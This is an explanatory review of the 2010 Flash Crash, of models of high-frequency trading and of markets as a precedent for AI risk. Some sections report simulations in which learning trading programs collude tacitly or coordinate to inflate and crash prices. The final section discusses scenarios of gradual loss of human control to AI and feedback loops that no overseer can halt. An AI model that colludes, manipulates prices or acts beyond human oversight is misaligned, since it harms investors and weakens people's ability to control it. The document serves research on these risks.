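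Careful firms can also make a crash worse. Many firms compare the fast price data they buy from an exchange with the slower public data, and stop trading if the two don't match. On 6 May 2010 the NYSE's paid data feeds were late by an average of only 0.008 seconds, but its public data was more than 20 seconds late for several stocks. Trading programs detected the mismatch and stopped. Each firm had good reason to protect itself from bad data, but together they removed buyers from the market when buyers were most needed.

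The official investigators did not think these pauses played a dominant role, while Aldrich and colleagues gave the data delays more weight. Min and Borch conclude that reliable firms are not enough and that regulators should consider stronger duties for market makers. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement for derivatives, for example, requires market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day. But a duty to keep trading would conflict with a firm's sensible decision to stop when it can't see what its programs are doing.

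### What traders came to regard as normal

MacKenzie noticed a change in how people in the industry thought about time. Alison Crosthwait of Instinet wrote on an online forum that CME's five-second pause had given "ample time for market participants to consider their positions". Five people commented, and none disagreed. MacKenzie, who remarked that "it takes me five seconds to blow my nose", found this more troubling than anything in the crash.

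Five comments are a tiny sample, and Crosthwait had a point, since prices recovered after the pause. The exchange suggests that some professionals had accepted trading so fast that people can barely take part, but not that they had accepted crashes. MacKenzie reports that many traders and regulators found this crash deeply unnerving.

Beunza and colleagues think regulators may lack a way to learn from failures that stop short of a disaster. In 2005, for instance, there was a crisis in the market for collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans or bonds. Apart from an occasional article in a trade magazine, nobody investigated it, and a few years later these securities were at the center of the financial crisis.

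They also suggest that the Flash Crash may have been an "epistemic accident", meaning one caused by a belief that was well founded but wrong. Engineers can never fully understand a new technology, so some of their reasonable beliefs about it will be false. Such accidents should recur until people discover the mistake, whereas Perrow's normal accidents seldom repeat. As evidence, they cite the months investigators needed to explain the crash and Nanex's claim that similar extreme events had happened earlier. If they are right, traders may have had good reasons for thinking the market was safe, and the charge of normalization would be unfair.

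### Nuclear plants have written limits

A foam strike was a deviation because the shuttle's design requirements ruled it out. It is harder to say what counts as a deviation in a market. Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012), in *Computer trading and systemic risk*, compared financial markets with British nuclear power, where regulators put numbers on the risks they will tolerate:

| Risk from a nuclear site | Limit per year |
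|---|---|
| Death of a member of the public: unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of a member of the public: broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents that kill 100 or more people: new plants should stay below | 1 in 100,000 |

If the risk to a member of the public falls between the first two figures, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Each plant also has a "design basis", the range of faults and outside events it must withstand. Bloomfield and Wetherilt found nothing like this for market crashes. Financial regulators try to avoid "disorderly" markets, but they don't say how many crashes would be too many. Economists don't agree on how large a fall counts as a crash.

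This is a serious objection to the strict version of the argument, because if nobody had set a safe range, no event could clearly fall outside it. Comparison with the past doesn't settle the matter either, because Angel found reports of sudden falls and recoveries in 1906 and 1919, before computers. In 1919 the ticker also fell behind the market, much as the public data feed did in 2010.

But traders and regulators do share some unwritten limits. In 2004 Citigroup made nearly £10 million from a sudden burst of trading in European government bonds. The British regulator took the profits and imposed a further £4 million penalty for violating general principles of business, though it didn't accuse the bank of breaking the law. On 6 May 2010 the exchanges agreed within hours that thousands of trades were clearly erroneous. But unwritten limits can shift more easily without anyone noticing, which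 makes normalization both more likely and harder to prove.

Regulators could write down a target, such as no more than one fall of 5 percent in five minutes, without news, every 20 years. If such falls came more often, regulators would have to make the market safer or openly relax the target. Checking whether a market meets the target is difficult. Engineers can infer a reactor's condition from measurements such as temperature and pressure, but researchers still disagree about whether a market shows any recognizable signs before it crashes.

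### Whether the recovery was luck

The best argument for treating the Flash Crash as tolerable is that the market recovered quickly. MacKenzie thinks the losses were modest, and the market's fall over the whole day was not especially dramatic.

Cliff and Northrop reply that this was mostly luck. If the crash had come in the last 15 minutes of trading, the market would have closed before prices could recover. Traders in Tokyo, already worried that Greece might default, would have seen New York's largest one-day drop with no explanation. Cliff and Northrop think those traders would have sold heavily, Europe would have followed in the morning, and the result could have been a worldwide collapse larger than any before it. Chilton, the CFTC commissioner, worried instead about a crash in the morning, when European markets were still open. Angel noted that if the fall had been slightly earlier and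 steeper, the old circuit breaker would have closed the market for an hour, which might have caused a panic.

These scenarios show that the harm depended partly on timing, but Cliff and Northrop are too confident about theirs. The E-mini trades after the stock market closes. On 6 May it took about ten minutes to return to its level before the plunge, so traders in Tokyo might have seen futures prices recover before their own market opened. But buyers might have stayed away if they couldn't trade the underlying shares. Nobody can say how likely a worldwide collapse was, so it would be hard to justify calling the outcome pure luck or treating the recovery as proof of safety.

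Hindsight also affects which warnings people remember. Cliff and Northrop acknowledge the common criticism that people who study technological failures are wise after the event. Angel's letters look impressive because a crash followed, but they also raised the possibility of sabotage by a terrorist or an angry employee, and investigators found no sabotage in the crash of 6 May. To judge how good the warnings were, we would also need to count the warnings about disasters that never came and the rapid price swings that traders handled without trouble.

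### Telling normalization from justified tolerance

People who have normalized a risk and people who have sensibly accepted it may behave in the same way for years, since both keep the system running. The difference lies in how they respond to new evidence:

| What to look at | Normalization | Justified tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| A limit that an event has exceeded without harm | People relax the limit because nothing bad happened | People keep it, or change it for some other good reason |
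| A near miss | People lose interest once prices recover | People ask how much worse it could have been |
| The estimated risk | It falls sharply after each recovery | It changes only as much as the evidence supports |
| Costs and benefits | Nobody compares them | Somebody compares them in writing, including who would bear the losses |

A good outcome is still some evidence of safety. If someone thought crash rates of once in 20 years and once in 100 years were equally likely, a decade without a crash should make them about 60 percent confident in the lower rate. If they became 95 percent confident, they would be giving that decade far too much weight.

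In January 2010 the SEC drew confidence from the smooth trading of autumn 2008, which is the closest match to Vaughan's idea before the crash. But the SEC also asked questions about liquidity, so it hadn't treated the matter as closed. The NYSE's decision in 2007 to drop its restrictions on trading between shares and index futures might be a better case. The exchange was normalizing deviance if it dropped them because nothing had gone wrong for years, but not if it had evidence that they no longer worked.

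The record after 2010 suggests that regulators, at least, deliberately tolerated the danger rather than believing it had gone away, because they built their safeguards on the assumption that buyers might disappear again. But without a stated limit on the number or size of crashes, or an estimate of what a bad one would cost, they can't show that the risk they accepted was reasonable.

### Limits of the interviews and reviews

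Vaughan could study what people said before the disaster because the official inquiry released transcripts of the discussions between NASA and Morton Thiokol in the hours before the launch. No comparable public record exists for trading firms on the morning of 6 May 2010. Min and Borch's interviews began more than seven years later, so they are good evidence of how firms handled risk when the interviews took place, but not of what traders believed before the crash.

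People who have normalized a risk also won't describe it as a risk when a researcher asks. Those who agree to talk may want to look responsible. Min and Borch suspect that Tyler Capital let them publish its name partly because it hoped to set a standard for the industry. They reduced these problems at Tyler Capital by checking what staff told them against internal documents and their own observations, but researchers couldn't do that at firms that refused to let them in.

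The expert reviews have a different weakness. *The future of computer trading in the financial markets* names normalization of deviance as a cause of instability, though it found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had increased volatility. It comes from the same British government project as Cliff and Northrop's review, so we shouldn't count it as independent confirmation. Cliff and Northrop worked for publicly funded programs on large, complex computer systems, and they recommended major public investment in simulating markets. They therefore had reasons to see the crash as an example of the problem they studied, though that doesn't make them wrong.

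Documents from before May 2010 would be more useful than further interviews. For example, the SEC's internal notes on Dendreon might show whether staff saw the stock's 69 percent fall in under two minutes as a warning, as another agency's responsibility, or as a problem that was resolved when the price recovered.

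## Models of the speed race and of machines trading with machines

Researchers can run a model of a market as often as they like, changing one assumption at a time, which they can't do with a real crash. Models can help researchers understand why firms keep automating, and whether programs that trade with one another can cause a crash when none of them malfunctions. The models' conclusions depend on their assumptions, only some of which researchers have checked against real data.

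### Why firms race

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains how a race for speed can continue even if every firm would be better off without it. In the paper's model, a share's value follows a public signal, such as the price of an index future, and firms can pay to see the signal sooner. Ordinary investors arrive at random to buy or sell. A trading firm can act as a market maker or "snipe", which means trading against other firms' out-of-date quotes.

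Suppose a market maker offers a share worth $20.00 at $20.01, and a jump in the futures price raises the share's value to $20.03. This starts a race like the ones Aquilina and colleagues measured in London. If the market maker is one of five equally fast and equally well-informed firms, its cancellation arrives first only one time in five.

Now suppose that out-of-date quotes are worth $50,000 a day to the firms that win these races, and that a faster connection costs $10,000 a day. Two equally fast firms share the money, but if only one is fast, it wins everything. These invented numbers give the following daily profits:

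| | Firm B stays slow | Firm B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stays slow | A: $25,000; B: $25,000 | A: $0; B: $40,000 |
| Firm A buys speed | A: $40,000; B: $0 | A: $15,000; B: $15,000 |

Each firm earns $15,000 more by buying speed, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore buy it, and each ends up with $15,000 instead of the $25,000 it would have earned if neither had.

The remaining profit attracts more firms. Let *P* be the daily value of out-of-date quotes, *c* the cost of speed and *N* the number of fast firms. A sniper earns *P*/*N* − *c*. Firms stop entering when this reaches zero, so *P* = *Nc*, which means five firms in the example. The market maker collects an amount *R* from ordinary investors through the spread, but loses a share (*N* − 1)/*N* of the races:

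market maker's profit = *R* − *P*(*N* − 1)/*N* − *c*

Firms can switch between the two roles, so this profit must also be zero, which gives *R* = *Nc*. Investors pay $50,000 a day through the spread, and the five firms spend the same amount on speed.

Faster technology doesn't end the race, because the money goes to whoever is first, however fast the others are. Budish and colleagues tested this with exchange data accurate to a millisecond. The New York Fed's *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides by Budish, describes the profits from such opportunities as looking like a "constant" that the race had not reduced. The London study later confirmed that such races were common.

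The model depends on free entry and on the assumption that seeing public information slightly sooner has no value to society. Free entry is doubtful, since six firms won most of the London races. If new firms can't easily enter, the existing ones keep some of the money as profit instead of spending it all on speed.

The same reasoning helps explain why programs had earlier replaced people. If we relabel the table's choices "quote by hand" and "use a program", it shows roughly the choice Nasdaq's dealers faced when the bandits began trading against their old quotes. A dealer could prefer a market where everyone quoted by hand and still have good reason to buy a program.

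### Haldane's tragedy of the commons

Haldane compared the speed race to a "tragedy of the commons", in which people who each act in their own interest ruin something they share, such as a pasture. Here the shared resource is liquidity in a crisis. Fast firms offer narrower spreads on ordinary days and drive slower market makers out of business. If the fast firms then stop trading in a crash, few slower ones are left to replace them.

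Haldane supports this with a simple model of price risk. Slower market makers hold shares longer, which exposes them to larger price changes. The difference in risk grows if price movements persist, meaning that one fall makes another more likely. In Haldane's simulation, a slow trader who held shares for 50 periods faced about nine times the variance of a fast trader who held them for one, even after Haldane adjusted for the usual effect of holding shares longer. The slow trader therefore has to charge a wider spread and loses customers to the fast one.

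The simulation set the Hurst coefficient, a measure of persistence, to 0.9. A coefficient of 0.5 means that past movements don't help predict future ones. Haldane cited a 2010 study of selected US shares, which found that the coefficient, measured over 15-minute intervals, had risen above 0.5 since about 2005. This supports the direction of the argument, but not the choice of 0.9. The rise also coincided with the financial crisis, so it may have had causes other than HFT.

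### Auctions ten times a second

Budish and colleagues blame the speed race on exchanges processing orders continuously, one at a time. They propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, find the price at which supply meets demand, and carry out all the resulting trades at that price.

Suppose the share's value again jumps from $20.00 to $20.03 while a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $20.01. The market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it is too slow, several snipers bid for the shares in the same auction. Arriving first no longer helps them, so they have to outbid one another. The price rises to nearly $20.03, and the market maker loses almost nothing.

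A trader who was a thousandth of a second faster than others would benefit only when news arrived in the last thousandth of a second before an auction, which would happen one time in a hundred. Market makers would lose less to snipers, so they could charge narrower spreads.

In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also argued that traders would offer more shares with batching, which would make very brief crashes less likely. They added that continuous markets are implicitly designed for infinitely fast computers, while batching works within the limits of real ones.

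The case for batch auctions is stronger on trading costs than on crashes. An auction needs buyers, and on 24 August 2015 some ETF auctions attracted so few orders that trading resumed at bad prices. If market makers switched off their programs for several minutes, as many did on 6 May 2010, running an auction every tenth of a second would not bring them back. Batch auctions would also leave trading to machines, since people can't make ten decisions a second.

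### Whether machines create a different kind of market

A group led by the physicist Neil Johnson made the stronger claim that markets change in kind at speeds too high for people to respond (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*). A revised version of the paper appeared in a journal in 2013. The group included Eric Hunsader of Nanex, the data company that had disputed the official account of the Flash Crash.

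They searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for movements that met three conditions:

- The price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row.
- It changed by more than 0.8 percent in total.
- The whole movement took less than 1.5 seconds.

They found 18,520 such events, at least a dozen per trading day across all the shares. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

The sizes of events that lasted more than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Share price changes over longer periods also often follow this pattern. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice a checkmate. The researchers interpreted the breakdown as a sign that people no longer take part below these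 times, leaving an "all-machine phase".

They explain this with a model in which *N* traders look at the last *m* price movements and use whichever of their strategies has worked best recently. There are effectively 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. If 1,000 traders look at the last ten movements, there are 2,048 strategies, so few traders share one. If they look at only the last three, there are 16 strategies, with an average of about 63 traders for each. Large groups then buy or sell at the same moment without intending to.

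The typical size of a price swing, σ, is approximately:

- With more strategies than traders: σ = √*N* × √(1 − *N*/2^(*m*+1))
- With fewer strategies than traders: between *N*/√(3 × 2^(*m*+1)) and about 1.4 times that amount

In the example, σ is about 23 in the model's own units with 2,048 strategies, and between 144 and 204 with 16. The swings are six to nine times larger with 16 strategies, although the number of traders is the same.

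The conclusion depends on assuming that very fast programs use little past information and have few strategies to choose from. Johnson and colleagues inferred this from the need for speed. They couldn't tell from their price data which traders were programs or what strategies the traders used, and they acknowledged that other explanations might fit.

They also noticed that the ten shares with the most events were all in financial institutions, and compared the events to tiny cracks that appear before a structure breaks. A simpler explanation is that bank shares were very volatile in 2008, so more of their price swings exceeded the fixed limit of 0.8 percent.

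### The reply about order-routing rules

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, replied that US market rules caused most of these crashes. They examined 5,140 crashes from September to November 2008 and from May 2010. October 2008 had 2,919, and May 2010, the month of the Flash Crash, had 491.

They blamed intermarket sweep orders, which exist because of the trade-through rule. Such an order lets a trader buy at worse prices on one exchange if the trader also sends orders to take the best displayed quotes on the others. The rule protects only the best price on each exchange, so the trader can ignore all the other offers on those exchanges.

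Suppose exchanges A and B each have 300 shares on offer at $20.01. B has another 5,000 at $20.02, but A has only 100 at each cent above $20.01. A trader wants 2,300 shares immediately. The trader buys the 300 protected shares on B and sends an order for 2,000 to A. That order pushes the price on A to $20.18, a rise of 0.85 percent in 17 steps, while 5,000 shares remain available on B at $20.02. Johnson and colleagues would have counted this as an extreme event.

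On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent on the NYSE in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. All but the first of the 58 trades came from sweep orders.

Golub and colleagues attributed 67.9 percent of the events to sweep orders. In another 4.6 percent, an exchange had sent part of an order to the best quotes elsewhere and then filled the rest itself at poor prices. They couldn't classify the remaining 27.5 percent. They had no data on who had placed the orders, but they thought HFT firms were the likely source because of the speed and because ordinary investors can't send sweep orders.

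These events also affected other traders by widening the gap between the best bid and offer across all exchanges. The gap averaged 0.24 percent of the share price in the minute before an event and 0.58 percent in the minute after.

The later study *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) also found a simple cause for most of the events it examined. In at least 60 percent of them, a single market order caused the largest part of the price change, which doesn't require programs to react to one another. Fewer than 40 percent of the prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades, so many of these movements were more than momentary errors.

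Together, these studies weaken the claim that machines create a different kind of market. A large order can exhaust a small order book whether a person or a program sends it. Automation still matters because a matching engine can fill the whole order before anyone offers a better price, whereas the specialist and the crowd on the old trading floor had time to respond.

Didier Sornette and Susanne von der Becke took a position between these views in Foresight's *Crashes and high frequency trading*, a 2011 review for the British government. They thought flash crashes closely resembled older crashes but happened faster. In their view, the underlying problem was too many traders using similar strategies that reinforced price movements, and better technology wouldn't solve it. They expected more flash crashes and didn't rule out entirely new effects.

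If the SEC abolishes the trade-through rule in 2027, researchers can test the routing explanation. Traders would no longer need sweep orders to comply with the rule, though they could still send a large order to a single exchange. If sudden price movements became much rarer in comparable market conditions, that would support Golub and colleagues' explanation.

### A simulated crash that spreads through borrowing

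An agent-based model is a simulation in which many separate programs, called agents, follow their own rules and interact. Researchers can use one to study how a fall in one share spreads to others. Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, built a model with four parts:

- A bank lends money to investment funds.
- The funds use their own money and the loans to buy several different assets.
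- Each asset has its own order book.
- Algorithmic traders place orders in these books alongside the funds.

The funds have agreed to limit their leverage, the value of their holdings divided by their own money. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans. Its leverage is 5. If the shares fall by 5 percent, they are worth $95 million. The fund still owes $80 million, so its own money has shrunk to $15 million and its leverage has risen to 6.3. To bring leverage back to 5, it must sell $20 million of shares, about a fifth of its holdings, leaving it with $75 million.

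In the model, a flash crash can spread when a price falls far enough to push a fund over its limit. The fund sells, and its orders use up the buy orders in the order books. Prices fall further, and other funds that own the same assets have to sell too. They may also sell assets that had not yet fallen, which spreads the crash to those assets' order books. A fund defaults if it can't repay its loan even by selling everything.

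Most earlier models of such forced selling used a fixed formula for its effect on prices. Paulin and colleagues instead simulate order books, which can run out of buyers. The price may then suddenly fall much further than a formula would predict, and it can recover when traders return.

The researchers found that the danger depended strongly on how the algorithmic traders behaved, how the funds managed their borrowing, and which assets the funds had in common. When many funds owned similar assets, spreading investments across more assets did not consistently speed up or slow down the crash. A plausible reason is that a fund with more assets loses less when one of them falls, but can spread the crash to more assets. To the researchers' surprise, the system became more stable in some circumstances when the funds' holdings overlapped more.

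They also measured how much time regulators would have to intervene. Their results suggest that precautions such as limits on borrowing may work better than a response during the crash.

The model leaves out two features that mattered on 6 May 2010. It has no futures or other contracts that link assets, and each asset trades in only one place. Paulin and colleagues consider these omissions cautious, because such links would give a crash more ways to spread. But links can also bring in buyers, such as the arbitrageurs who bought in the first minutes of the Flash Crash. The model also assumes that all assets are equally easy to trade.

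The researchers compared the simulated prices with patterns in real markets, but this is a weak test because agent-based models have many adjustable settings, and different combinations can produce similar patterns. Paulin and colleagues also set up their order books so that flash crashes would happen. Their simulation therefore shows that borrowing is enough to spread a flash crash from one asset to another, but not how often real crashes spread this way.

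### Programs that learn to trade less

The agents in older simulations mostly follow rules that a person wrote, as did the mutual fund's selling program on 6 May. Some newer programs use reinforcement learning, trying different actions and repeating the ones that earn the most. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses this method.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with several such programs. Each program knows what an asset is worth. It trades with a market maker, with "noise traders" who buy and sell at random, and with investors who respond to the price but ignore information about the asset's value. The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

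A simplified example shows what they could gain from cooperating. Suppose two programs know that a share priced at $20 is worth $23, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent. Their profits depend on how much each buys:

| What the programs buy | Price they pay | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 100,000 shares (competition) | $22.00 | $100,000 |
| Both buy 75,000 shares (cooperation) | $21.50 | $112,500 |
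| One buys 112,500, the other 75,000 | About $21.88 | About $126,600 and $84,400 |

Two trading programs each earn more if they both hold back, but either could earn still more by cheating. When they hold back, the share's price stays further from its true value, so the price gives other investors less accurate information.

In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignore information, the simulated programs learned to punish cheating. They traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near the expected level. If it moved far from that level, they traded aggressively again, which reduced everyone's profits. A program that cheated would gain once and then lose money in later rounds.

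This strategy fails if random trading often moves the price, because the programs can't tell a cheat from a noise trader. It also fails if prices already reflect information well. Dou and colleagues proved that even perfectly rational traders couldn't sustain this cooperation in those conditions. But their programs earned more than they would have under competition, because they learned badly.

The programs use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the profit to expect from each action in each situation. Ignoring profits in later rounds, a program updates its estimate like this:

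new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × latest profit

The number *a* sets how quickly older results lose weight in the program's estimates. Suppose a program estimates that it will make $100 from aggressive trading and $60 from cautious trading. It trades aggressively, but noise traders move the price against it and it loses $200. If *a* is 0.5, its estimate for aggressive trading falls to −$50. It switches to cautious trading and may never correct the estimate, even though the loss was only bad luck. If *a* is 0.01, the estimate falls only to $97 and the program keeps trading aggressively.

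A program that overestimates a strategy after a run of good luck keeps using it, so later results correct the estimate. Aggressive strategies have the most variable profits, so the programs are most likely to abandon them by mistake after a run of bad luck. Once all the programs trade cautiously, they all earn more.

Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, the researchers' summary for general readers, calls cooperation based on punishment "artificial intelligence" and cooperation based on bad learning "artificial stupidity". When there is less random trading, the first becomes easier but the second becomes weaker, so a rule that reduced one could increase the other.

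### Whether real trading firms would behave this way

Dou and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept. Their programs all use the same algorithm with the same settings, and remember only one previous round. They say that making the programs identical helps to produce the result but isn't strictly necessary. They argue that real trading systems may also be alike because they are built on similar underlying models.

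They also argue that no firm would want to gain an advantage with a better algorithm, because its rivals would then upgrade too and the profits would disappear. This is hard to reconcile with the speed race. In Budish and colleagues' model, each firm buys faster technology although all of them end up worse off, and real firms have spent heavily on speed for years. Firms might compete over better algorithms in the same way.

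*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about profits. In its model, investors' AI systems learn from similar data, find the same opportunities and compete the profits away. If every investor used AI, the extra profit after costs would be zero. The evidence comes from simulations adjusted to match real data, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. Similar programs can produce either high profits or none, depending on whether the modeler lets them limit their trading.

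Another objection is to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there could be a secret agreement when the researchers themselves deny any "agreement, communication, or intent". This is a fair point about the word's ordinary meaning, but other investors lose the same amount whether or not the programs agreed on anything. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank conference, says regulators detect collusion among people by looking for communication or shared intent, which may not work for programs.

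Results from Q-learning may not apply to other kinds of AI either. In a Stanford Digital Economy Lab article (2025), researchers who had studied simulated fund investors doubted that Q-learning programs and large language models would respond the same way to a rule about the price of leaving a fund.

### Programs that plan a bubble

The simulated programs described so far react to recent prices. Newer work by the same group gives them a planning module, so they can account for how a trade now will change their opportunities later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) also includes arbitrageurs with limited means and investors who buy because prices are rising and sell because they are falling.

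Suppose a share is worth $20. Several planning programs buy together and push the price to $21. The rise attracts the trend-following investors, who push the price to $24. The programs then sell to them, and the price falls back to $20. The programs can also push the price too low and then buy back cheaply.

This is harder than trading less. Once the price reaches $24, each program has a reason to sell before the others do. If a program departs from the plan early, no large bubble forms, so the others have little profit to withhold from it as punishment. When trend-following was strong, the simulated programs still learned to coordinate, using rules based on past prices. Prices became more volatile, and the bubbles ended in falls that looked like crashes.

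The result depends on trend-followers who keep buying without learning that they are losing money. It also requires that there be only a few informed programs and that arbitrageurs be too weak to stop them by selling at $21. Goldstein adds that early theoretical work suggests people may still have an advantage over AI programs in many cases.

Nobody has yet confirmed this behavior in a real market. Goldstein says researchers use simulations partly because suitable market data aren't readily available. The Consolidated Audit Trail could show regulators that several firms' programs bought at the same time and later sold at the same time, but regulators would probably need to test the programs to find out whether they had learned to create a bubble or had only reacted to the same news. The CFTC's attempt to get easier access to trading firms' source code failed in 2020.

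## The case for and against using markets as a precedent for AI

Writers on AI risk often cite the Flash Crash. Some use it to show that programs from different firms can together cause a failure nobody intended, and one well-documented case is enough for that. Others use it to forecast how people will hand control to AI. A forecast needs more support, because other fields would have to resemble markets in the ways that mattered.

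### Three uses of the Flash Crash

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, pairs each of six catastrophic risks with a historical event. The 1973 military coup in Chile represents a sudden loss of control to AI, and the Flash Crash represents a gradual one, in which minor disruptions weaken a system until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Chin points out that the market collapsed in minutes after a transition that took years, so AI could cause a sudden disaster without a sudden jump in its abilities. Chin accepts that the crash killed no one and did not take away people's autonomy.

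The crash fits poorly with Chin's scenario for gradual loss of control, in which AI takes over people's jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. Machines did take floor traders' jobs, but the traders' unemployment didn't cause the crash. The crash is evidence that slow adoption can end in sudden failure, but it is not evidence for or against the economic part of the scenario.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the crash to illustrate the risk of feedback loops among AI agents, systems that take actions to pursue goals with little supervision. In a feedback loop, each system's actions change what the others respond to. Feedback loops can also lead to wars and ecological disasters, but flash crashes happen much faster. Competition pushes firms to use trading programs that act faster than the people overseeing them, so Hammond and colleagues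 expect more instability wherever fast agents interact. They think the instability could get much worse if a handful of AI models made the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is accountable. The crash is their example of diffusion of responsibility, in which no single group is mainly responsible for the technology that does the harm. They then tell a fictional story about companies that automate their own management, which has four stages:

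1. AI helps the companies that use it.
2. Companies gradually hand over control, because automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with one another.
3. People can't agree on when or how much to slow down.
4. The automated companies form a "production web" that can operate without people and has no commercial reason to protect them.

The first two stages resemble the history of the stock market. Rule 611 wrote a version of the second into US law by letting trading venues ignore a person's quote but not a computer's. The fourth stage has not happened. Market makers trade with one another all day, but much of their income comes from outside investors, who can trade less or put their money elsewhere. Market makers therefore still have a commercial reason to serve people, even in a market run by machines.

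### Their facts about the crash

All three works put the loss at roughly $1 trillion. This is a fair estimate of the loss at the market's lowest point, but much of it was temporary. The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at one stage but closed down 348, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a news summary of the official report. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that use AI agents, more accurately says the crash "temporarily wiped" about $1 trillion off share values.

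Critch and Russell make a more important mistake when they write that people were able to intervene after the crash and "reverse the damage", which they warn might not be possible with more powerful AI. The recovery began after an automatic pause, and most prices were back near their earlier levels before the exchanges cancelled any trades. The exchanges cancelled only the most extreme ones. Some people switched their programs back on or decided to buy, but nobody organized a rescue. The recovery therefore isn't good evidence that people could control the market in an emergency.

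Hammond and colleagues write that trading volume rose to almost eight times the previous day's level, and attribute this to HFT. An eightfold rise is plausible for the worst minutes, but the explanation is doubtful because HFT firms' share of E-mini volume was lower on 6 May than on the three days before. Hammond and colleagues correctly report that later research found HFT had contributed to the crash without causing it.

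Chin attributes the fall to one large order and the selling by high-frequency programs that followed it. This is close to the official account of the futures market, but it leaves out how nervous traders already were and the second crisis the investigators described, in individual shares. That second crisis is at least as relevant to AI, because many programs withdrew when prices or data looked wrong, as people had instructed them to.

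These accounts also spread from paper to paper. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts its case study from Hammond and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm the trillion-dollar and eightfold-volume figures that appear in both. The paper adds that ordinary algorithms, not AI agents, exploited the market's imbalances that day. According to the paper, agents would have more flexible ways to do this and might even destabilize a market on purpose.

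### The argument in five premises

None of these works sets out the whole analogy step by step. A full version would need five premises:

1. People hand over decisions in small steps, none of which looks like giving up control.
2. Competition punishes anyone who keeps doing the work by hand.
3. The machines become too fast for people to supervise.
4. When something fails, people fix that fault and carry on.
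5. Eventually there is no practical way back.

If all five were true of markets and will be true of AI, the history of trading is a reasonable guide to what comes next. It would still be a single case, and writers on risk chose it because it went spectacularly wrong. Automatic telephone exchanges also replaced human operators, and hardly anyone cites that as a warning. A careful forecast would have to include uneventful cases like that one.

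### Small steps and narrow goals

The first premise describes markets well. Computers carried orders, then matched many of them, and later set most of the prices. Regulators and exchanges could hand over one job at a time because each program had a narrow goal. For example, the mutual fund's selling program on 6 May 2010 could only sell futures at 9 percent of recent volume. It couldn't choose to sell something else or wait until the next day.

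Suppose the fund had instead told an AI agent to protect it against a fall in share prices by the end of the week. The agent might choose between futures and options, decide when to trade and write its own execution program. It might also start other agents to help, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls sub-agents. One instruction would hand over several jobs that took decades to pass to machines in the stock market. Delegation to AI may therefore happen in larger steps, which would give people fewer chances to stop between them.

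A program with a narrow goal is easier to predict, but it can still do harm. An agent with broader understanding might also have done better than the program, because it could have noticed that the price had fallen sharply and that buyers were disappearing, and stopped selling.

Hammond and colleagues also point out that agents that learn change their rules in response to one another, whereas a fixed trading program follows the same rules until somebody rewrites them. A learning method that reliably settles on the best strategy when one agent uses it alone may cycle between strategies when several use it together. In some theoretical models, behavior becomes chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different outcome. Such chaos becomes more common as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues know of no such chaos in today's most advanced AI systems.

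### Competition outside markets

Competition was unusually harsh in trading because tiny differences in speed decided who got the money. A person who checked each order would have lost every London speed race. A law firm doesn't usually lose a client by taking an extra hour to have a person check a contract, so it should be able to keep people involved for longer than trading firms could.

The pressure to automate remains even when speed matters less. Chan and colleagues expect people to rely on agents even for high-stakes legal and financial work, because human alternatives such as hiring a lawyer may become relatively slow and expensive. This is closer to what happened to human dealers when the minimum spread fell to a cent, and they could still do the job but no longer earned enough from it.

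The history of markets also suggests that governments can change how strongly competition favors machines. The NYSE's floor kept most of its business while the old trade-through agreement protected its quotes, and lost it after that protection ended. A government could similarly slow delegation to AI, for example by requiring a human decision in certain cases, but it would have to apply the rule to all competitors. The old agreement also had a drawback, because it made investors wait.

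### Stopping the machines

Trading machines became too fast to supervise, but exchanges can still stop trading, as they did in May 2010 and March 2020. A short halt does fairly little harm because investors keep what they own until trading resumes. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar enforced pauses for AI systems that interact in other important areas.

Such a pause needs somebody with authority over the place where the systems meet, and sometimes there may be no such place. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a shop that cuts a price slightly, causing a large number of shopping agents to switch to it at once. The shop reacts to the surge in demand, and all the agents then respond to its reaction. If the agents buy from thousands of separate websites, no exchange operator can halt the trading. The paper presents fast feedback loops outside high-frequency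 trading as the new danger from AI agents.

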